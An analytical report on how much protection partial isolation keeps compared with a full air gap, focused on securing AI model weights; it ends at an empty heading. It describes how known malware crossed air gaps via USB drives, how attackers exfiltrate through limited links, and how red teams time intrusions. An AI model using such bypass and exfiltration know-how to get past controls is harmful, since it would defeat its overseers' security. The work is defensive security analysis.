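# Estimating how much protection partial isolation retains compared with a full air gap

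## What is being compared, and how would retained protection be measured?

An air gap keeps a computer or network physically separate from less trusted systems, especially the internet. Governments, banks, hospitals and operators of power and water networks use air gaps to protect secrets and machinery. Air gaps are inconvenient because staff have to bring in every software update and take out every result by hand. Many organisations therefore choose partial isolation, leaving a few controlled connections open and accepting some extra risk to make the system easier to use. Analysts estimate this extra risk in several ways, which may not all measure the same thing.

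Companies that develop advanced AI must choose between partial isolation and a full air gap for their model weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. But a model that serves customers has to receive requests and send answers, so the developer can't put a full air gap around every copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, proposes five levels of defence, SL1 to SL5, and the upper three include some form of isolation.

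### The full air gap

RFC 4949, a glossary of internet security terms, defines an *air gap* as a separation between two systems that have no physical connection and no automated logical connection, so that data crosses "only manually, under human control". Under this definition, carrying a file from one machine to the other on a disk does not close the gap. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* states explicitly that the protected machine cannot connect wirelessly either.

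An air gap in this sense still lets some data through. Attackers have breached real air gaps through disks carried in and out, people with access, and equipment suppliers. The probability of a successful attack on an air-gapped system is therefore above zero, and a fair comparison has to include it.

People also use the term "air gap" loosely. *What is an air gap?* (Flinders and Smalley, 2024), a guide for IBM, lists physical air gaps alongside "logical" ones, which consist of software partitions and network segments. It adds that logical air gaps are less secure because the systems remain interconnected. A subtler case is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works on defending AI developers against the most capable states. It describes a network with no outside connections and, within it, "Weight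 Enclaves" that hold the models. It calls the enclaves air-gapped, but staff on the surrounding network deploy code to them and send requests to the models through managed interfaces. The outer network therefore has an air gap, but the enclaves are only partially isolated from the network around them. A comparison of two "air-gapped" designs should first establish what each is connected to.

### Four forms of partial isolation

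A filtered gateway is the most open form of partial isolation. Traffic flows both ways through a device, often a firewall, that checks it against rules such as a list of allowed destinations. *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems* describes the firewall's software rule set as both its greatest strength and its greatest weakness. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) covers a hardened version for classified networks, which blocks every flow by default and passes only data that matches predefined rules. An attacker can still reach the gateway's own code, the systems on the allowed list, and whatever software on the inside has to open the permitted files. Stolen data can also leave inside legitimate traffic. Because there are so many ways to hide data within other data, the Australian Cyber Security Centre judges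 that a gateway handling complex files can narrow the hidden channels but is unlikely to close them. *Cross domain approach and architecture*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate risk.

A bandwidth-limited link can carry traffic in both directions but caps how much can leave. At SL4, RAND wants the cap enforced in hardware, for instance by a low-capacity cable, and suggests keeping total yearly output over all connections below about 5% of the size of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues put a physical cap at the edge of each enclave so that the limit holds even when nobody notices the theft. The cap does not stop an attacker from getting in, sending commands, corrupting files, shutting the system down, or removing anything small, such as an encryption key. The method also assumes, as the draft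 standard states, that the models are much larger than the outputs that legitimately cross the boundary.

A one-way link goes further and removes one direction of traffic. The usual device is a data diode, hardware in which the manufacturer has physically disconnected either the transmitting or the receiving side, so the direction can't be changed through software. An attacker on one side can send data or receive it, but can't do both over the same line, and so can't probe the far side and read its replies. The GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, gives this rationale in its security manual, saying that diodes make it much harder to launch an attack and extract information by the same path. An organisation that needs traffic both ways has to build a second path, which restores a two-way connection, though with a separate checkpoint for each direction.

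The least open form is a network that staff connect only for approved transfers, which they supervise in whichever direction they have approved, and then disconnect. Between sessions an outsider has nothing to probe, so an attacker has to slip something into an approved transfer, or deceive or recruit the people who approve it. RAND's SL5 comes close to this. Several people must approve anything that leaves its "completely isolated network", such transfers should be rare, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month by all routes together. Under the RFC 4949 definition, the network still has an air gap if staff carry the data out on an encrypted disk, but not if they plug in a cable, even for ten minutes. RAND also permits outside connections for uses critical to production, so a system that follows the SL5 benchmark could have an air gap or lack one.

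The order from open to closed is only a rough guide to safety. A fast outward-only diode would let an insider send out an entire model, while a slow two-way link could make the same transfer take years.

### Why direction matters

NCC Group's *private sector cyber resilience and the role of data diodes* distinguishes between using a data diode to protect secrets and using one to protect physical assets such as power stations and blast furnaces. These uses require data to flow in opposite directions.

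Industrial plant operators commonly install outward-only links. Owl Computing Technologies' *All Data Diodes Are Not Equal*, a vendor's paper, gives the standard example: a control network exports live readings for remote monitoring, and no malware can come in along the same line. Such a link makes remote commands impossible but does not prevent leaks, since anything that malware or a dishonest employee places on the sending side will go out with the readings. This trade-off suits a pumping station, because its readings are not very secret and a false command could be disastrous.

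An inward-only link does the reverse. An intelligence agency can use one to bring material from a less secret network into a more secret one without letting anything return by that route. But the incoming files may carry malware, which can corrupt or destroy what it reaches even if it can't send data out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise treats inward flow as a threat to the protected system's integrity and availability, and outward flow as a threat to its confidentiality. It also describes a combined attack, in which malware enters by one path and sends data out by the return path. An inward-only diode stops that attack only if the system has no other outbound path.

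For protecting model weights, an inward-only link suits a training network, where data enters and the weights stay. The network is still open to poisoned training data, which Thiergart and colleagues list as a threat. They consider the best available screening insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. An outward-only diode on the same network would block remote control but would not stop the weights from leaving. RAND suggests using diodes at SL4 to prevent tampering with monitoring logs, by sending the logs to a separate network where an intruder cannot edit them.

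The same diode can therefore retain nearly all of an air gap's protection against one harm and almost none against another, so an estimate of retained protection is ambiguous unless it names the harm.

### What an estimate has to name

The asset matters as much as the harm. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, covers the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A bandwidth cap that makes stealing terabytes of weights very slow is close to useless for a secret that small. The time period matters too, because a capped link that protects the weights for a month may not protect them for five years.

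RAND sorts attacking operations into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and intends each security level to stop the tier of the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues now call the 2024 levels "weight security levels", but the definitions are unchanged.

| Tier of attack | Rough size of the operation | Matching level of defence | Isolation in RAND's benchmark for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
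| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 likely thwarts them | None specific to the weights |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 likely thwarts most of them | None specific to the weights |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3 likely thwarts them | Restricted software interface, capped output or isolated network |
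| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state infrastructure | SL4 likely thwarts most of them | Separate storage with a hardware cap on all output |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 could plausibly thwart most of them | Completely isolated network, or weights sealed in special hardware |

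The levels also include guards, staff vetting, supply-chain checks and many other protections. An SL5 system would be safer than an SL4 system for many reasons besides isolation, so the difference between the two levels cannot measure how much isolation contributes.

### The measure

Take one asset, one harm, one attacker and one period. Let C be the probability that the attacker succeeds against an ordinarily connected system, P the probability against the same system under partial isolation, and A the probability against it behind a full air gap. The air gap reduces the risk by C − A. Partial isolation reduces it by C − P. Retained protection is the second reduction as a share of the first:

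retained protection = (C − P) / (C − A)

Suppose C is 0.80, P is 0.35 and A is 0.20. (These numbers and the others below are invented.) The air gap removes 0.60 of risk and partial isolation removes 0.45, so partial isolation retains 75% of the protection. The residual risk, which is the chance of success that remains despite the defences, is 0.35 with partial isolation and 0.20 with the air gap, or 1.75 times as high. Both figures are correct, but an advocate of the connection will quote the 75% and an opponent will quote the 1.75.

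| Invented case | C | P | A | Retained protection | Risk relative to air gap (P / A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 75% | 1.75 |
| Very strong air gap | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 95% | 5.0 |
| Air gap that barely helps | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 50% | 1.06 |
| Base case, five independent attempts | 1.000 | 0.884 | 0.672 | 35% | 1.3 |

Retained protection and relative risk can each mislead on their own. With a very strong air gap, partial isolation keeps 95% of the protection but still leaves the owner with five times the risk of a full air gap. If theft of the asset can't be reversed, that fivefold risk may well be reason enough to choose the full air gap. With a weak air gap, the relative risk of 1.06 makes the two designs look interchangeable, although partial isolation provides only half of the air gap's small benefit.

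The weak case also shows that the ratio is unreliable when an air gap barely helps. Any error in P changes retained protection by that error divided by (C − A). In the base case, an error of up to 0.05 could put the result anywhere from about 67% to 83% instead of 75%, which an analyst can tolerate. In the weak case, the same error could put it anywhere from zero to 100% instead of 50%. If C equals A, there is no protection to retain and the ratio is undefined. An air gap may help least against the attackers who most worry AI developers, and for those attackers the three probabilities are more informative than the ratio.

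Retained protection also depends on the number of attempts. RAND asked its experts about a single operation and noted that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If five attackers try independently, each with the base-case odds, retained protection falls from 75% to 35% with no change to the system. Real attempts are seldom independent, since whatever stops one attacker may stop them all, but a longer period or more attackers will generally lower retained protection.

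The baseline, C, should describe the same organisation with the same guards, staff and software, but with ordinary connections instead of isolation. If the analyst uses a badly defended company instead, C rises and partial isolation appears to retain more protection than it does. In the base case, lowering C from 0.80 to 0.50 cuts retained protection from 75% to 50%.

Retained protection can also exceed 100%. Flinders and Smalley point out that air-gapped machines fall behind on updates and take in files from portable drives that may carry malware. Replacing those drives with a well-built one-way link could make the system safer against some harms than it was with the air gap.

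### What each method observes

Nobody can observe C, P and A directly for a serious attacker, so analysts infer these probabilities from related evidence. Red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system as a real adversary would, measure how long the testers take to get in or to get the data out. Data-rate calculations show how fast a file of known size could leave, assuming the attacker is already inside. Attack-surface counts give the number of interfaces, pieces of code, people and physical routes through which an attacker could act, but not the chance that an attack through any one of them succeeds. Cost studies give the price of an attack. Of these methods, only expert elicitation, a set procedure for collecting and combining specialists' estimates, can estimate the probabilities directly, though those estimates are opinions.

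## How well do full air gaps protect in practice?

An attacker's chance of success against a full air gap, A, depends on the gap's design and on how staff run it day to day, so partial isolation should be compared with air gaps as organisations operate them. Most public evidence on how air gaps fail comes from owners who test their own isolated networks for leaks and from investigators who find malware built to cross the gap.

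### Unintended connections

Operators of many Secret and Top Secret networks check automatically that the networks are still isolated, according to an appendix to RAND's 2024 report. RAND describes the method, which some practitioners call "blue-dye testing", in its SL4 benchmark. The operator places a program inside the protected system that keeps trying to copy itself and to contact an address on the internet. If it gets through, the system has an unintended route out. RAND also wants a team to start from the server that holds the weights and search by hand for routes the program would miss.

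One expert told RAND that unintended communication events occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. This figure is hard to use because RAND does not name the expert or the networks, and does not make clear whether it covers one network or many combined.

That ambiguity alone greatly changes the estimated risk. Suppose an intruder is already inside one network and could exploit one event in twenty (an invented figure). If the 300 events were spread evenly over 1,000 networks, the intruder would have about a 1.5% chance of at least one usable opening in a year. The chance would be about 14% if they were spread over 100 networks, and close to 100% if they all happened on one.

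RAND also doesn't say how severe the events were. A stray message that lasts a second and a cable that joins two networks for a month might each count as one event. RAND doesn't say how many of the events an attacker could have used, either. An attacker would have needed malicious code in place at the right moment, or someone outside to notice the opening before the operator closed it. Networks that run these tests may well be safer than networks that don't, but the tests find only the routes that the program tries. They would miss a USB stick in somebody's pocket, or a link to another internal network that doesn't itself reach the internet.

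So the figure can't be turned into a probability. But if the expert is roughly right, even organisations with strict rules and long experience have networks that are not always isolated.

### Malware built to cross the gap

The main public study of intrusions is *Jumping the Air Gap*, a white paper by the Slovak security company ESET (2021). It compares all 17 publicly known malware frameworks, or sets of malicious programs that work together, for attacking air-gapped networks. The frameworks had appeared over about 15 years. ESET included only those with a hidden offline channel that could at least bring data out of the isolated system. It had no samples of three of the 17, which it knew only from Vault 7, a leak of CIA documents.

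All 17 frameworks attacked Windows, were used for spying, and relied on USB drives to carry data across the gap. Most let the attackers work remotely. The attackers first infected an internet-connected computer, for instance through an email attachment, and the malware there hid code on a USB drive when someone plugged one in. When an employee took the drive to an isolated machine, the code ran, either automatically through a flaw in Windows or because the employee opened a disguised file. The malware then gathered files and hid them on the drive. Once the drive was back in the connected computer, the malware there sent the files to the attackers. A few frameworks involved no internet-connected computer, and ESET concludes that someone on site prepared the drives and collected the results.

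Even after a breach, the air gap limited what attackers could do. About half of the frameworks could only send data out, so their operators could not change the malware's instructions or fix mistakes once it was inside. Most of the others accepted only a small set of commands.

ESET reports that several of the frameworks were active for many years before anyone exposed them, but it gives no average for how long they went undetected, and some of its dates are estimates. The longest-hidden example, according to SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage*, is USBStealer, which dates from 2005 and which nobody described publicly until 2014. A victim could have found it earlier without disclosing it, so it may have gone undetected for less than nine years.

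More fundamentally, the study can't measure A because it counts attack frameworks rather than the networks they breached. Suppose each framework had breached ten networks. Those 170 breaches would be alarming if there were 500 air-gapped networks worth attacking, but almost negligible if there were 100,000. Nobody has published the number of such networks or the number of failed attempts.

The 17 also include only frameworks that somebody discovered. Security companies find new malware largely through reports that their products send from customers' machines, and air-gapped machines send none. ESET calls this a significant blind spot. ESET's definition also excludes sabotage malware that never reports back and employees who simply copy files.

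The count can also overstate thefts, because finding a tool doesn't prove that it was used to steal anything. Ramsay, one of the 17, collected documents into a hidden folder, but Schneier's *Ramsay Malware* notes that ESET could not determine how Ramsay's operators got them out of air-gapped systems.

ESET found no confirmed attack that used physical emissions such as sound or radio waves. RAND lists malware called badBIOS among its examples of communication across an air gap, but ESET says no peer-reviewed account of such an attack has appeared. Researchers keep demonstrating new techniques in the laboratory, most recently the one described in *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026), but defenders have much better reason to worry about USB drives.

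### Cases old and new

Stuxnet shows how much an air gap depends on people and suppliers. The worm, which came to light in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. RAND cites press reports that it arrived through hacked suppliers and that a Dutch mole helped the operation. Even if the plant's owners had forbidden every network connection, they would still have had to let equipment and engineers in.

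The Agent.btz worm spread through US military networks in 2008 by simpler means. A Russian retrospective, *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек* (Antipov, 2026), traces the infection to flash drives from a nearby kiosk. The Pentagon took about fourteen months to clean it up.

In 2024 ESET described GoldenJackal, a spying group whose tools it had detected at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019 and 2021. At the embassy, an infected office PC put malware on USB drives. ESET believes that an employee then used an isolated PC to open what looked like an ordinary folder, which installed a program called GoldenDealer. GoldenDealer wrote a description of the isolated PC onto the drive. When the drive returned to the office PC, another copy of the program sent the description to the attackers and downloaded more software, which ran on the isolated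 PC the next time somebody plugged the drive in there. The attackers' speed was therefore limited by how often embassy staff carried the drive between the two PCs.

ESET had to infer parts of this. It never found the original infection, the component that first spread to the drives, or the one that copied stolen files onto them. It identified the 2019 attack only by working backwards from a different set of tools, which it discovered in May 2022. The group used those tools against a national government body in the European Union until March 2024. ESET describes them as capable of targeting air-gapped systems, but that doesn't establish that they stole data from one.

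A case from Japan shows better how far an infection can spread. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that the army used infected USB sticks on a closed network from March 2024 until February 2025. Six sticks in a batch of eight carried the malware. Staff had connected them to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data such as unit movements. The malware came to light by chance, after a soldier complained that a computer was slow.

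The army's rules required staff to scan external drives on receipt and again during use. According to a later Japanese report, 三村 (2026), *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明*, the army found that personnel had brought the sticks in outside official procurement and that nobody had checked them for viruses before use. It could not establish where the sticks came from. These numbers measure exposure, and an exposed computer did not necessarily lose any data. But they do show that a closed network ran for almost a year with malware inside and that staff did not follow the scanning rule.

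Attackers are still developing this kind of tool. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes to a group backed by North Korea. One program hides the files on a USB drive and replaces them with malicious shortcuts of the same names, so a user who tries to open a document infects the next machine. Another uses the drive to carry commands in and stolen data out. Park describes what the tools can do but does not name any air-gapped organisation that lost data to them.

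News coverage also sometimes describes partially isolated networks as air-gapped. *Chinese hackers hijack auth flow, spy on isolated network for a decade* (Toulas, 2026) uses the term for a network in which a group called Velvet Ant hid for about ten years. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attackers passed commands through an internet-facing web server connected to the isolated segment. Because outsiders could reach the network through a server, it was only partially isolated, and the case is evidence about P, the attacker's chance of success under partial isolation. Counting it as evidence about A, the chance of success against a full air gap, would make air gaps look worse than they are and partial isolation look better by comparison.

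### How air gaps decay

Most of these failures began with somebody doing ordinary work. An isolated network still needs new data and software, and its results have to reach the people who use them. If the approved way of moving files is slow, staff will be tempted to use whatever drive is at hand. To remove that temptation, RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for taking out or gluing up USB ports, removing Wi-Fi hardware, and banning phones, laptops and USB sticks from the area around the protected machines.

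Maintenance is harder to ban. When a machine breaks down, a technician may need to plug in a diagnostic laptop that was on the internet the day before. Any malware on the laptop gets the same access as the technician. The pressure to connect something is greater in an emergency, because managers want the service back and a temporary cable may be the quickest fix. RAND warns that a capable attacker can disrupt a critical service on purpose, expecting staff to connect debugging equipment to a system that should stay isolated. The attacker might also persuade an insider to change the network's configuration.

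Unless somebody records and removes a temporary connection of this kind, it stays in the network after it is no longer needed, and security assessors may still describe the network as air-gapped. Automated exfiltration testing helps because it checks the current network rather than its documentation. There is no equivalent test for drives and laptops, so owners have to control them through guards, searches and locked ports.

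### Can isolation make a system less secure?

Some of the decay comes from the isolation itself because, as Flinders and Smalley point out, air-gapped machines fall behind on updates. The known malware relied heavily on flaws that updates can fix. More than three-quarters of ESET's 17 frameworks used malicious Windows shortcut files or the autorun feature, and Microsoft had patched more than ten critical flaws in the handling of shortcut files over the previous decade. That is about one a year, so a machine three years behind would be missing roughly three of the fixes. Antivirus software on isolated machines also becomes outdated. SecurityWeek reports that observed activity from most of the frameworks stopped soon after researchers exposed them. The operators may have given up, or outdated software on the isolated machines may no longer have been able to detect the frameworks.

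Isolation also makes monitoring and recovery harder. Velvet Ant's victim was only partially isolated, but most machines in the affected segment had no internet access. As a result, according to SecurityBrief UK, the response team could not download trusted replacements for the software the attackers had altered. The team had to match components to several versions of Linux by hand and rehearse the repair in a purpose-built laboratory.

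Defenders of air gaps can accept all of this and reply that an unpatched flaw endangers only a machine that an attacker can reach. An internet-connected server with the same flaw might face attack within days from anyone in the world, whereas somebody has to carry the attack to an isolated machine. Prompt updates also don't help against a zero-day, a flaw that the vendor has not yet fixed, and the strongest attackers are the most likely to have zero-days. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas says that air gaps add protection but don't stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems or poor habits.

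The reply is convincing for theft if the owner pays for the extra work. An intruder who exploits an old flaw on an isolated machine still has to get the data out, which is usually much easier on a connected machine. The reply is weaker for sabotage, because the malware may not need a way out.

Keeping software up to date behind a full air gap takes considerable extra work. RAND's SL5 includes every control from the lower levels, and SL3 requires production systems to install critical updates within seven days. An AI developer that keeps its weights on a fully isolated network would therefore have to bring in checked software almost every week, and each delivery gives an attacker another chance to introduce malicious code. Skipping deliveries avoids that risk but leaves known flaws unpatched. A well-built one-way link into the network could make deliveries faster and easier to inspect.

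### What this means for A

For a state-backed attacker who can spend years on one target, A is clearly above zero. ESET wrote in 2024 that only advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-resourced groups that are often linked to states) had built frameworks for attacking air-gapped networks. This suggests that A is much lower for ordinary criminals, although agent.btz and the Japanese sticks show that careless staff can do part of an attacker's work. We can't estimate A for either group from this evidence because nobody knows how many networks were attacked or how many attacks failed.

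A also depends on what the attacker wants. The frameworks ESET studied collected documents, screenshots and details of the computers, all of which fit on a USB stick. Frontier model weights can take up terabytes. For SL5, RAND requires that devices carrying data out of the isolated network hold no more than about a hundredth of the weights. If staff follow that rule, the route that worked in every known framework is much less useful for stealing weights, though it would still work for stealing an encryption key or a research secret. The historical record may therefore overstate A for the theft of weights.

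Assuming a perfect air gap, with A at zero, would still be a mistake and would distort the comparison. In the invented base case, where C is 0.80 and P is 0.35, partial isolation retains 75% of the air gap's protection if A is 0.20. That figure would be 56% if A were zero and 90% if A were 0.30. Nothing published so far narrows this wide range much.

Raising A alone is no better. Technicians, suppliers and USB drives also reach networks with a filtered gateway, so evidence that these routes defeat air gaps is usually evidence that they defeat partial isolation too. An analyst who raises A because of the Japanese case should also raise P, unless the controlled connection would have replaced the USB drives.

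## How long does a red team take to reach and remove protected data?

Records of real attacks on air gaps omit most failed attacks, so they can't show how often attacks succeed. A red-team exercise records failures too, because the organisation that commissions it knows when the attack began and how far it got. The organisation can also run the same attack against two versions of its network, one more isolated than the other. But the exercise measures times, while retained protection is a comparison of probabilities. The assumptions used to convert one into the other can completely change the estimate.

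### Running the clock

Before a test, the organiser chooses a target (say, a dummy file as large as the model weights), the testers' starting access, the team's size and skill, and a stopping date. A result such as "nine days" means little without these details.

In an invented example, testers start outside a network, take control of the server that holds a protected file on day 9, and finish copying the file out on day 40. The time to compromise is 9 days. The time to exfiltrate is 31 days, or 40 days including the break-in. If the defenders notice the copying on day 12, the time to detection is 12 days from the start of the attack but only 3 days from the compromise. If they then cut the connection on day 14, the testers leave with about a sixth of the file.

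An organiser who stopped timing on day 9 would record a defeat for the defenders, even though they had kept most of the file. That result would be right if the target were an encryption key, which takes almost no time to copy. The time to copy a large file depends mainly on the connection's bandwidth, so an analyst can calculate it without a red team. Tests are more useful for measuring how long the break-in takes and whether anyone notices.

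The testers' starting access matters most when comparing degrees of isolation. Organisers often give testers an account or a machine inside the network so the team doesn't spend its paid weeks looking for a way in. This works well for testing internal defences, but it doesn't test the boundary, which is where a filtered gateway differs from an air gap. A fair comparison needs testers who start outside. For the air gap, that means letting them try to get in through USB drives, suppliers and staff, which the owner of a working system may well refuse.

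A team that has already attacked the open version of a network knows its layout when it attacks the isolated version, so isolation will appear to slow attackers less than it does. Using a new team for each version avoids this, but then a difference in times may reflect only a difference in skill.

### Calculating the time instead

Analysts who can't run such a test sometimes calculate the time to compromise from a list of the system's known flaws. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) describes a model for doing this from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The laboratory applied it to CS60, part of an industrial control system, to estimate how much the owners had reduced the risk by improving security after a review.

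In the model, the attacker needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. An attacker who already has an exploit for one of the machine's known flaws gets in quickly. Without one, the attacker picks known flaws at random and tries to find or write an exploit for each. If no known flaw is usable, the attacker has to wait for a new flaw or discover one. The expected time to compromise, T, is the average of these three cases, weighted by their probabilities:

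T = r × t₁ + (1 − r)(1 − u) × t₂ + (1 − r)u × t₃

Here r is the chance that the attacker has a suitable exploit ready, and u is the chance that this attacker can't use any of the known flaws. Both come from simple formulas:

r = 1 − e^(−vm/k)

u = (1 − f)^v

Here, v is the number of known flaws on the machine, m is the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and f is the share of flaws that an attacker of this skill can exploit. The constant k is 9,447, the number of flaws in the public database that the laboratory used.

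For an attacker with an exploit ready, t₁ is 1 day. For an attacker who has to find or write an exploit, t₂ is 5.8 days multiplied by the expected number of flaws the attacker must try. For an attacker who needs a new flaw, t₃ is (1/f − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8 days.

Some of these inputs have better support than others. The figure of 5.8 days is the average time between the announcement of a flaw and the release of code to exploit it, according to a 2004 Symantec report. The figure of 30.42 days is an estimate of the average time between discoveries of new flaws, based on research on operating systems. McQueen and colleagues chose one working day for t₁ "somewhat arbitrarily", after finding one source that suggested a few days and an experiment in which pairs of amateurs needed about four hours. They assumed that novices have 50 ready exploits because a website offered 50 that were trivial to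 use, and they also assumed the figures for higher skill levels. The values of f are based on one expert's judgement of 20 flaws.

The team focused on the machine with the most flaws that would give an attacker full control. The improvements had cut its known flaws from 19 to 11.

| | Novice | Beginner | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits ready (m) | 50 | 150 | 250 | 450 |
| Share of flaws the attacker can exploit (f) | 15% | 30% | 55% | 100% |
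| Days to compromise, 19 known flaws | 55.5 | 13.2 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Days to compromise, 11 known flaws | 79.1 | 15.2 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Days to compromise, no known flaws | 193.4 | 92.0 | 45.9 | 21.0 |

The expert's time is the simplest to calculate. The expert can exploit every flaw, so u is zero and the first try always works. With 19 flaws, vm/k is 19 × 450 / 9,447, or about 0.905, which makes r about 0.60. The expected time is then 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 5.8, or 2.9 days. With 11 flaws, r falls to 0.41 and the expected time rises to 3.8 days.

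Scanning tools found 154 serious holes across the whole system before the improvements and 21 afterwards, a fall of 86%. The improvements delayed the expert by less than a day, because the weakest machine still had 11 ways in. The formula gives 5.6 days if a single known flaw remains, so removing 18 of the 19 flaws gains the defender 2.7 days, and removing the last one gains more than 15. For partial isolation, this suggests that whether an attacker can reach any known flaw through the permitted connection matters much more than how many flaws the connection hides.

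### From days to risk

*Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) extends the calculation to a whole attack. It graphs the steps from scouting to damage and looks for the quickest route. For an expert who wants to control the equipment, scouting takes 1 day, breaking in takes 2.9 days and causing the damage takes 2 days, for a total of 5.9 days. After the improvements, the total is 6.8 days.

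To convert these times into risk, McQueen and colleagues assumed that the probability of a successful attack is inversely proportional to the time it takes. The expert's probability of success then falls by 1 − 5.9/6.8, or about 13%. Across all skill levels, the estimated reduction ranges from 2.6% to 13.9% for taking control of the equipment and from 11.4% to 29.1% for denial of service, in which the attacker blocks the system's normal messages. The 2.6% figure is for beginners, who would need an estimated 60 days to work out how to control the equipment, so taking two more days to break in adds little to their total time.

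The 2005 paper reports that the time to compromise increases by 13% to 30%, but the times in its own table increase by about 15% to 43%. The 13% to 30% range is actually the reduction in risk, assuming that risk is inversely proportional to the time to compromise.

McQueen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how attackers respond to a longer task, and another reasonable assumption gives a very different answer. Suppose the attacker has the same chance of succeeding each day that the attack continues, and takes an average of 5.9 days before the improvements and 6.8 days after them. The improvements then lower the probability of success within a week from about 69% to 64%. Within a year, the probability is practically 100% in both cases, so the improvements make practically no difference. An attacker who can keep trying for a year would probably get past even the version with no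 known flaws, since the expected time for that version is only 24 days.

The team also acknowledges that the model ignores flaws that several machines share, and that it spreads exploits evenly over all flaws although attackers are more likely to have exploits for widely used software. Nobody had validated the estimated times. The follow-up paper, *Quantitative Risk Reduction Estimation Tool for Control Systems* (2006), did not resolve these problems. McQueen and colleagues concluded that significant gaps and difficult research problems remained, though they thought a usable tool was within reach. Other researchers have since revised the metric, for example in *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*.

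The inputs from 2004 and 2005 are also out of date. If an attacker with a modern AI model can write a working exploit in one day instead of 5.8, an expert would need one day whether the machine has 19 known flaws or 11, and the improvements would have no benefit. A state with a stock of zero-days might not need a known flaw at all. McQueen and colleagues considered a cruder model in which any remaining known flaw is enough to let an attacker in, so the improvements to CS60 did not reduce the risk. They rejected it as too pessimistic in general but saw some merit in it for a highly skilled attacker determined to get into one particular site, which fairly describes the attackers who most worry AI developers.

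CS60 is also a poor guide to isolation. The tested system connected to the internet through a simple switch and had no firewall, either before or after the improvements, so the comparison measures the effect of fixing flaws while isolation stayed the same. The model covers only machines that an attacker can already see, so it gives no estimate for a full air gap. The analysis also doesn't cover data theft, because the industrial owner cared mostly about control and availability.

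### The same attack on a more divided network

Bishop Fox, a security testing company, measured how separation within a network slows an attacker. According to its report, *Efficacy of Micro-Segmentation*, the work began on 16 March 2020 and was commissioned by Illumio, which sells micro-segmentation software and wanted to measure how effective its own product was. Micro-segmentation divides a network into small zones and restricts which machines can exchange data.

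Illumio also built the test networks. Bishop Fox describes three versions, each with 100 machines and stricter limits than the last on what each machine could connect to. The testers looked for exposed ports (openings through which a machine accepts connections), used them to move from machine to machine, and stopped timing when they got into a database named "crown_jewels". They knew beforehand that micro-segmentation would be the defence and planned their attack around it, which made the test harder on the product than if they hadn't known.

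Bishop Fox reports that the time needed to reach the database "increased by" 450% under the middle policy and 950% under the strictest, compared with a control network. The testers could find 44% fewer ports under the strictest policy than on the control network. The team also tried the middle policy on larger networks and reports that the time rose a further 489% with 1,000 machines, to 22 times that of the control.

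These percentages are inconsistent as written. A 450% increase means 5.5 times the original, and a further 489% increase would bring the total to about 32 times. But 4.5 × 4.89 is 22, so "increased by 450%" probably means the attack took 4.5 times as long. By the same reading, the strictest policy made the attack take 9.5 times as long.

Illumio (2020) announced that segmentation slowed attackers "by up to 22X". That figure compares a segmented network of 1,000 machines with a much smaller control network, so part of the slowdown may come from the testers having more machines to search. The smaller ratios, for networks of 100 machines, are better evidence of the effect of segmentation.

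Even a large slowdown may not protect against a patient attacker. Suppose an attack on the open network takes one day on average, the strictest policy multiplies that by 9.5, and the chance of success is the same every day. (The one day is invented.)

| Time the attacker has | Chance of success, open network | Chance of success, strictest segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 63% | 10% |
| 7 days | 99.9% | 52% |
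| 30 days | Almost 100% | 96% |
| 1 year | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Judging by the first row, segmentation would look excellent against an attacker with little time. For an operation that lasts several months, like those RAND expects from crime syndicates, it makes almost no difference unless the delay gives defenders time to notice the attack and respond. Bishop Fox did examine how much detectable network traffic the testers generated, but such traffic is useful only if somebody is watching for it.

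The test also timed only the testers' movement through the network until they reached the database, so it left out crossing an outer boundary and getting the data out. It had no air-gapped version for comparison, so the results can't show how much of an air gap's protection partial isolation retains. They do support the narrower conclusion that restricting connections inside a network can make a skilled team take several times as long to reach the data, even when the team knows about the restrictions.

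### An AI model on classified networks

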